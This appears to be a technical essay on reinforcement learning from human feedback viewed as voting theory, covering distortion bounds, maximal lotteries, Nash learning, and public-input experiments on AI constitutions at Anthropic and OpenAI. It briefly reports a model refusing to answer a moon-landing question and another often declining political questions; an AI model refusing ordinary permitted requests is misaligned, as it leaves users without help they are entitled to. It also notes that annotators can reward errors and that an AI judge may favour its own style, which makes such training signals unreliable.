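$$\eta\,\big(\ell\,\bar{u}(y) - L\,\bar{u}(z)\big) \;\le\; P(y,z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,\bar{u}(y) - \ell\,\bar{u}(z)\big)$$

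Let $b$ be the Borda winner, which RLHF selects when there is no KL penalty, let $a$ be the response with the highest average utility, and let $m$ be the average utility of a randomly drawn opponent. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. The Borda score of $b$ is at least as high as that of $a$. Averaging the inequalities over opponents gives $L\,\bar{u}(b) + (L - \ell)\,m \ge \ell\,\bar{u}(a)$.
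2. The winner's Borda score is at least one half, so $m \le (L/\ell)\,\bar{u}(b)$.
3. Substituting the second result into the first gives $\bar{u}(a)/\bar{u}(b) \le (L/\ell)^2$, and $L/\ell$ is equal to $K$.

The upper bound is 1.17 at $\eta = 1$ but 25 at $\eta = 10$, so RLHF has a better guarantee when people choose less reliably. This is because people who waver over small differences but not over large ones reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another. That information is lost when people always choose the better response.

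The KL penalty can greatly increase distortion. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which annotators mostly compare two responses with a third that the base model almost never gives. Those comparisons determine the rewards of all three. The penalty then keeps the policy from moving to the third response, so it can only shift probability between the other two, whose relative rewards are unreliable. Distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and some ways of pairing responses for comparison make it unbounded.

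In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the base model gives. For a version of RLHF that caps rewards, they find that distortion without a mismatch is of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, it is roughly of order $\eta B$ in a representative range of penalties, where $B$ bounds how much the log-probabilities of the two response distributions can differ. This suggests that developers should collect comparisons of responses from the base model they plan to train. It also makes the exponential result less alarming, because that result depends on an avoidable choice of data.

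### Asking people for more than one comparison

All the results so far concern average utility, but developers may also care about how benefits are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but ranking by the product of utilities puts the first response ahead. One comparison per person is not enough to detect this difference, because an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree.

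Asking each annotator to judge the same two answers twice, in different wordings, can distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split into two committed camps. A person's two choices will match about half the time if everyone is indifferent, but nearly always if there are two camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each type of preference. Developers could then maximise whichever social welfare function they wanted.

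But the data must show which answers came from the same person. Ordinary RLHF discards this information by pooling all the comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its minimum distortion therefore remains at least $K$ however many comparisons each person makes. People are also inconsistent for reasons other than indifference. In the kidney-allocation studies, participants often changed their answers to controversial cases between sessions, and with two comparisons, someone who had changed their mind would look indifferent. Halpern and colleagues mention that asking people to choose the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide could also provide information.

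Once developers know individuals' preferences, they still have to combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that RLHF largely sidesteps this question, and they propose answering it openly. They assume that person $n$'s utility is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta_n$. A single list of numbers $\psi$, with one entry per feature, can then summarise how a model's decisions affect everyone, and person $n$'s gain over random decisions is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. Developers choose the achievable $\psi$ that maximises

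$$\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n \cdot \psi$$

where $w_n$ is the weight on person $n$'s welfare. They can add a limit on how much any person or group may lose, which is the kind of protection that training for votes lacked in the investment game. Someone still has to set the weights and limits, but they are at least visible, so people can object to them.

### What people ask for and what they choose

Even complete information about people's choices may be a poor guide to what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in PRISM, an earlier survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value.

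People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts, while others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. Others asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular, or objected to political correctness or censorship. Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings. A reward model that gives human-like responses one score for everyone cannot satisfy both groups. Many requests also had conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two responses does not record.

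Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the survey participants' conversations with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two conversations, the user chose the response with the most errors. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the accurate replies propaganda.

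Two cases are far too few to show how often people reward mistakes, but they show how it can happen. Annotators can favour accuracy only when they recognise it, and most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that users may therefore make models less truthful without knowing it. None of the repairs to the voting rule would prevent this, because the problem is already in the ballots. Giving annotators sources or time to check would probably help more.

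The written answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind rather than everything a person values. Two people who independently classified a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, so figures such as the 49% depend partly on who did the classifying.

### What developers still decide

Developers choose the annotators whose comparisons affect the final policy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that companies have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. If these annotators are not typical of the system's users, RLHF derives its objective from the wrong people's preferences. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would measure their preferences more precisely but would not make the sample more representative.

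Developers also choose the prompts. If a reward model is trained mainly on programming questions, its predictions of what people want from medical or political advice are extrapolations that depend on its features. For each prompt, developers decide which candidate responses to generate and how often each appears. These decisions are like drawing up a ballot, and in the example with X, Y and Z they were enough to change the winner.

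Finally, developers choose the loss function and how to prepare the training data. Training on everyone's answers approximates the Borda count, training on majority labels approximates Copeland's rule, and adding uniqueness weights changes how much each comparison counts. The strength of the KL penalty determines how far the winning response displaces the others. Developers normally make these choices for technical reasons, such as accuracy or stable training, and may not realise that they are choosing a voting rule.

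RLHF therefore counts as democratic AI only if the annotators are the system's users or fairly represent them, and the company states its rule for combining their comparisons. Publishing the loss function would technically meet the second condition, but few users could tell from the formula that a response most of them prefer might receive a lower reward than another.

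## Response policies that no alternative beats by majority

A developer who wants the majority's preferred response to win can leave out the reward score and train a language model directly on majority comparisons. The goal is a response policy that no other policy beats on average. Always giving the same response does not always achieve this, because in a Condorcet cycle every response loses to another.

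### Maximal lotteries

As before, let $P(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $z$. The majority margin is the difference between the two sides:

$$M(y,z) = P(y,z) - P(z,y)$$

If 60% of people prefer $y$, its margin over $z$ is 0.2. A lottery $p$ gives each response a probability, and it is a maximal lottery if it has no negative average margin against any response:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z$$

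A maximal lottery does not lose on average to any single response, so it cannot lose on average to another lottery, since every lottery is a mixture of single responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and a theorem of John von Neumann's guarantees that at least one always exists.

In the three-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. The condition then gives three inequalities:

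- Against A, $p_C \ge p_B$.
- Against B, $p_A \ge p_C$.
- Against C, $p_B \ge p_A$.

All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each response gets one third.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example with five users, X beats both Y and Z by a margin of 0.2. A lottery that chooses X with probability $p_X$ has an average margin of $-0.2(1 - p_X)$ against X, so it loses to X on average unless $p_X = 1$. Reward training ranked Y first in this example, but the maximal lottery chooses X whether or not Z is available, and adding exact copies of Y or Z doesn't change the result.

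Cycles with unequal margins give less obvious results. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. C has the lowest probability even though it was the Borda winner.

Now suppose one voter who ranked the options A, C, B moves B above C. B's lead over C grows from 3 votes to 5, but B's probability falls from 64% to 54%. Extra support for an option can therefore lower its probability. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list this failure of "monotonicity" as a drawback of maximal lotteries that the Borda count does not share.

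### Nash learning from human feedback

A response policy is already a lottery over responses, so developers can train a language model to approximate a maximal lottery. The usual method is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in two steps. Developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates $P(y,z)$. Because it judges pairs instead of scoring responses one at a time, it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

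$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi,\pi'), \qquad P(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;z\sim\pi'}\big[P(y,z)\big]$$

Game theorists call the solution $\pi^{*}$ a Nash equilibrium. Both players choose from the same policies, so $\pi^{*}$ wins at least half the time against any opponent. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. In practice, developers add a KL penalty for each player.

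Nobody can list every possible opponent, so training uses self-play. In one version, each response's score in round $t$ is its average win rate against the current policy, and the next policy shifts probability towards responses with higher scores:

$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y,z)\big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\lambda}$$

This resembles the formula for RLHF, but the scores change with the policy. Suppose that in the three-way cycle the current policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this policy C wins 57% of the time, A 50% and B 43%, so the update makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B starts to gain. The policy may keep cycling, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium.

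### The best guarantee from one comparison per person

No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below $K$, which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF matches this lower bound exactly.

The proof is shorter than the one for RLHF. Let $\pi_N$ be the NLHF policy and $\pi_U$ the policy with the highest average utility. Since $\pi_N$ does not lose to any policy, it does not lose to $\pi_U$. Applying the straight-line bound from the RLHF proof gives

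$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_N,\pi_U) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,\bar{u}(\pi_N) - \ell\,\bar{u}(\pi_U)\big)$$

so $\bar{u}(\pi_U)/\bar{u}(\pi_N) \le L/\ell = K$. The proof for RLHF has to use the straight-line bound twice, which is why its upper limit is $K^2$. At $\eta = 10$, NLHF is certain to deliver at least a fifth of the best possible average utility, while the proven guarantee for RLHF is only a twenty-fifth.

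The result also holds with a KL limit, if the policy is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the base model. It does not depend on which responses people compared, as long as every pair had some chance of appearing, whereas RLHF has no such guarantee.

### Minorities and near-copies

A policy can have a distortion of 1, the best possible, and still give a large minority nothing. Suppose 60% of people have a utility of 1 for one response and 0 for another, while the other 40% have the reverse. The maximal lottery always gives the first response. Average utility is 0.6, the highest possible, so the distortion is 1, but the 40% get a utility of 0. If the same people are in the minority on every prompt, they never get a response they value.

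Kim and colleagues point out that, given two responses, both RLHF and NLHF assign all the probability to the one with just over half the support, and that a tiny shift in opinion can transfer all of it to the other.

This sensitivity also explains why near-copies remain a problem. Exact copies of a response share its probability without changing the probabilities of other responses, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change the lottery however close they are. For example, suppose 50.1% of people prefer B to A, so B gets all the probability. Someone then adds a reworded version of A that most people like slightly better than the original and that 50.1% prefer to B. The new version beats both and gets all the probability, although hardly anyone's opinion of the substance has changed.

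### From the ideal lottery to a trained model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue, and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. In the first test, which had the same pattern as the example with X, Y and Z, three fifths of the voters ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. The model nearly always answered red after RLHF and blue, the Condorcet winner, after self-play. With green removed, the RLHF result switched to blue and the self-play result stayed the same. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, the model trained by self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained by RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

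These results match the theory closely, but the model had only three possible answers. With open-ended text, the preference model has to judge responses that nobody has compared. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much its errors can matter. Their method does not retrain the language model. It samples several responses to a prompt, asks a preference model about every pair, computes the equilibrium lottery and draws a response from it. With enough samples, the result satisfies

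$$2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi',\hat{\pi}) - 1 \;\le\; 3\,\varepsilon\,C$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the computed policy, $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error and $C$ is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. If the base model has ten equally likely responses and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.3, so no rival can win more than 65% of the time. With a thousand equally likely responses it is 30, which rules out nothing because the left-hand side can never exceed 1. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. On a dataset of text summaries, their method nevertheless won about as often as a fine-tuned model.

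Win rates also rose in other experiments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that in the original NLHF study, one version of the method won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model on a summarisation task.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical method, Direct Nash Optimization, on open models from 2023 and 2024. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five responses and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o scored all six from 0 to 6, and training favoured responses with clearly higher scores. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

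GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so part of the gain may reflect its bias toward responses like its own. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and Mistral's responses grew to more than five times their original length. They also warn that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical algorithm. One reason is that GPT-4o gave each response a single score. Scores cannot form a cycle, so this version restores the ranking that NLHF was meant to avoid. No people expressed preferences during training, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would treat disagreement among users.

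### Mishra's impossibility argument

All these methods are meant to find one policy for everyone. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no democratic method of training one model with human feedback can respect every user's private preferences.

In the first part of the argument, Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to annotators, concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right for training AI, and therefore wants developers to publish the rule they use. Allowing voting rules to choose at random weakens this part of the argument. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries. Developers who accept those conditions have a unique rule to use, but must also accept that the AI may give different responses to the same question.

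The second part uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can meet three conditions at once:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of preferences.
- **Pareto:** It never selects an option if everyone prefers another one.
- **Minimal liberalism:** At least two people each have a private choice between two options, and the rule never selects the one they like less.

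Mishra illustrates the theorem with two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". But these rankings do not produce a conflict, because selecting "not fascist" meets all the conditions.

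An example closer to Sen's own does produce one. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an AI assistant that may or may not tell crude jokes.

| Option | Ann's assistant | Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude | Clean |
| 2 | Clean | Crude |
| 3 | Clean | Clean |

In option 1 only Ann's assistant tells crude jokes, in option 2 only Ben's does, and in option 3 neither does. Ann dislikes crude jokes but would rather hear them herself than let Ben enjoy them, so she ranks the options 3, 1, 2. Ben likes crude jokes but would most enjoy seeing Ann exposed to them, so he ranks the options 1, 2, 3. Options 1 and 3 differ only in Ann's assistant, so her preference for 3 rules out 1. Options 2 and 3 differ only in Ben's assistant, so his preference for 2 rules out 3. Both of them prefer 1 to 2, which rules out 2, so no option remains.

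Ann and Ben already have separate assistants, so giving people separate models does not avoid Sen's theorem. The conflict arises because each of them cares about what the other hears. If they cared only about their own assistants, a clean one for Ann and a crude one for Ben would satisfy both. Mishra's argument therefore depends heavily on universal domain, which requires the rule to work even when people have meddlesome preferences. Designers could drop that condition, or decide that a preference about someone else's assistant should not count.

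Mishra also concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". That goes further than Sen's theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. In Mishra's more practical example, a student does not want to encounter language that they consider racist. A model that treats all users alike cannot suit people who want different things. Sen's theorem does not cause this difficulty, because the student's preference concerns only their own conversations.

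Mishra recommends a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task. A single model can also respond differently to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B. Any fixed lottery over A and B has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that knows each user's type can reach 1.

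### Proportional policies

If a system does not know who is asking, it can still give each response a share of the probability that reflects its support. The simplest way is to pick a person at random and give their favourite response. Pairwise comparisons do not reveal how many people have each favourite, but Kim and colleagues show that they do set an upper limit:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i, y_j)$$

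Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to every other response, so their share of the population cannot exceed its worst result, $u_i$. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the example with five users, the limits are 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z. They add up to 1, so the policy gives X 60% of the time and Y 40%, which exactly matches the users' first choices. With more options in contention, the match is usually only approximate.

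Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some share and always select a Condorcet winner. Their method therefore has a setting that ranges from proportional shares to a single winner. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. NLHF's choices beat randomly chosen films 77% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of selection. The fully proportional version won only 60% of the time, but every film's probability of selection was at least 49% of its share of first choices. With a setting close to proportional, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 under NLHF and 6.1 under RLHF.

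The benefit was less clear for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. For groups with different tastes in style, the guaranteed fraction rose from 38% under a standard method to 50%. For groups with different levels of expertise, it rose only from 13% to 14%.

Proportional policies do not protect private preferences, because the random draw does not depend on who is asking. When users split 60–40 between two responses, a proportional policy gives the minority its favourite 40% of the time, whereas a majority policy never does. But the average share of users who get their favourite falls from 60% under the majority policy to $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ under the proportional one.

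### Policies for overlapping groups

A system that knows something about its users can avoid much of this loss. If the groups do not overlap, developers can run NLHF separately for each group. But one user may belong to several groups, such as young people, parents and coffee experts, and can receive only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each policy.

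Brodkey and colleagues keep one lottery for each group and give each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. Each comparison a user makes updates the lotteries of all that user's groups. With enough data, the distortion within each group is at most $K$, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, their distortion approaches 1.

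They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups included the full sample, home workers and people with children. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF was worse for the worst-off group than ignoring preferences altogether. In a second test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-off group's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 under NLHF.

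The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Someone would also have to choose the groups for a real system, which would need data on which groups each user belonged to. The guarantee covers only the average member of each listed group, so a parent who disagrees with most other parents may still lose every contest. Group-specific policies also can't help where everyone must receive the same text, such as a public notice or a set of rules for the system itself.

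## Rules for an AI system written by the public and by its developer

Companies that offer chatbots usually train them on a single set of rules for all users, written by the companies' own staff. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to write an alternative set. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which is the closest comparison so far between rules written by the public and rules written by experts.

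### How written principles train a model

Each model learned its list of principles, called a constitution, through constitutional AI. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, then uses the principles to critique and revise its answer (Fortune, 2026). Developers train it on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model reads two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers use these choices to train a reward model, much as they use human annotators' choices in RLHF.

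Training draws one principle at random for each choice, so the list works like an electorate in which every principle has one vote. Suppose there are $K$ principles, and $p_k(y,z)$ is the probability that the model picks response $y$ over $z$ when it applies principle $k$. The share of choices that go to $y$ is then

$$P(y,z) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y,z)$$

An idea that appears in six principles counts six times. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements in the public's version because participants often submitted the same idea without seeing each other's wording. Nobody ranked the principles by importance in either constitution. When two principles conflict, the result depends on how many others support each side and on how the model interprets them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs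 to the model and think such choices need much more human input.

### Collecting statements and votes

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

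Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the team made everyone cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements.

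Only 275 statements remained after moderation, in which the researchers removed duplicates and offensive or irrelevant statements and reworded others where they could. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a constitution would not give the model a way to report anything. This was technically reasonable, but it also removed an opinion about what AI ought to do before anyone could count the votes for it.

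The researchers had written 21 "seed" statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt the seeds affected the result much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. The seeds did influence what people thought a statement should look like, as intended, because participants in pilots without seeds had been confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

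### Agreement across opinion groups

To choose among the 275 statements, the team considered opinion groups as well as vote totals. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. It found two groups, which the published chart shows as having 708 and 386 people. That makes 1,094 in total, 92 more than the reported number of participants.

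Each statement $s$ then gets a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no members who agree. It has the same form as the social welfare function that multiplies utilities, with groups in place of individuals.

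Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. One statement has 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, while another has 80% in both. The first has more support overall, at 83%, but group-aware consensus ranks the second higher because its score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, compared with 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 for the first.

Statements were added to the public constitution from the highest score down until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither probability can exceed 1, every accepted statement had the estimated support of at least 72.3% of each group. A simple majority was therefore not enough, and the smaller group could block any statement that more than 28% of its members did not support. This bears on an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes the process as a kind of majority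 rule.

The protection extends only to groups that the clustering detects. If a tenth of each group belongs to some minority, and all of them reject a statement that everybody else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is well above the cut-off. People with a rare disability might be outvoted in this way, because they probably disagree about most other matters and so end up in different clusters.

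The cut-off was also less precise than its three decimal places suggest. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements would have about 139, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. With that many votes, a statement with 85% support in both groups would score 0.72, give or take about 0.1. Half of all statements scored 0.70 or more, so many just below the cut-off may have been as popular as those just above it.

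### From public statements to training principles

Staff did the remaining work by hand. Two people separately divided the statements into distinct ideas, and three people separately merged the ones that overlapped. They settled disagreements by discussion. For example, they merged a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with another for help "in an honest manner". The team then rewrote every statement as an instruction to choose between responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

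Huang and colleagues describe these steps as threats to the validity of the result, and they published the data and code so that others could check them. The most consequential choice may have been how many of the public's ideas to include. The team matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which no participant had voted on, because its training methods were more likely to work with a constitution of similar length and density.

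The researchers judged that the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public asked more often for objectivity and impartiality, for example in a principle favouring the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It also wanted answers that are easy to understand and that adapt to people with disabilities. Anthropic's version had no specific principle on disability. Over half of the public principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour. Anthropic borrowed from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Participants seem to have written nearly all their principles themselves, though one closely follows Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

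### Differences between the two trained models

The models had the same base, human feedback data, prompts and random seeds, so only the constitutions could explain a difference in their behaviour.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
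| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules had practically no effect on capability. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which convert win rates into points. Paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The test found no significant difference in helpfulness. The 22-point gap in the last row is barely significant and means that raters would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues label this row "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness in the text. The slightly safer model came from Anthropic's rules if the text is right, or from the public's if the table is right.

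The models differed more clearly in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA gives a model questions with too little information to answer and checks whether it relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which may be due to the public's principle about disability. However, the team trained only one model on each constitution, so it could not measure how much bias scores vary between similar sets of principles.

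On political questions, neither model leaned more liberal or conservative than the other. But the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents rarely do. A representative sample of Americans wrote the model's rules, but people who want an impartial assistant need not want one that shares their politics.

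The public model gave more informative responses to factual questions. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how common those differences are.

As Huang and colleagues point out, none of these tests measured how closely either model followed its constitution. The tests also did not show whether participants preferred the model trained on their own rules, because the raters came from a separate company and judged only helpfulness and harmlessness. Participants voted on written statements, whereas players in the investment game voted on policies they had experienced. A person who agrees that AI should be impartial may still dislike a model that keeps refusing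 to discuss politics.

### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started from its existing Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, instead of asking people to write a document. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

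To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers gave the document to an AI model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank the same responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

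The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, as the ranking task suggests, a random ranker would score 50%. OpenAI also notes that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. The ranker might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Running the same model with no Spec, or with a different one, would have shown how much of the agreement was due to OpenAI's rules.

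The researchers looked for possible amendments to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, which a model checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher's method picked up subtler points, such as how people wanted a model to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but it would not work for a much larger survey.

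OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or practicality. According to the news site LLMBase, OpenAI accepted a change concerning political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI's general explanation is that participants judged single responses and did not have to consider wider effects, such as mass political persuasion or risks to children. The September 2025 Model Spec included clearer wording and several other improvements based on the exercise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

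OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also said in advance that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. Public input therefore had the most influence over defaults that users could often change.

A follow-up used the same participants to explain preferences as well as record them. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, collected about 15,000 criteria for good and bad responses to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). A response's score adds up the criteria it satisfies and divides by the highest total that any response could achieve:

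$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{satisfied by } y} \bar{r}_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $Z$ is the highest possible total. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from one person. When 982 people ranked new responses to some of the prompts, they preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time.

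Hitzig and colleagues offer this score as a diagnostic tool, not as the objective of a democratic system, although it could serve as that objective. They emphasise that the criteria represent the people surveyed and not OpenAI. They add that a higher score is not always better, because the public's criteria can conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

### Who writes the current documents

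As of late 2026, employees write the rules at both companies. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or suggest changes, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says that public criticism, feedback forms and efforts to gather democratic input have led to many changes, but none of these gives the public a vote on the final text.

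The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly face situations their instructions do not cover, so they need to understand human intentions and values. OpenAI therefore organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users can thus shape their own conversations a good deal, but they have no collective control over the rules that apply to everyone.

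Unlike the list of principles in the 2023 experiment, Anthropic's current constitution is a long document that explains the company's reasoning as well as the behaviour it wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks external reviewers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic consulted specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and asked earlier versions of Claude for comments. In the online edition, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it aims to keep all other training consistent with it.

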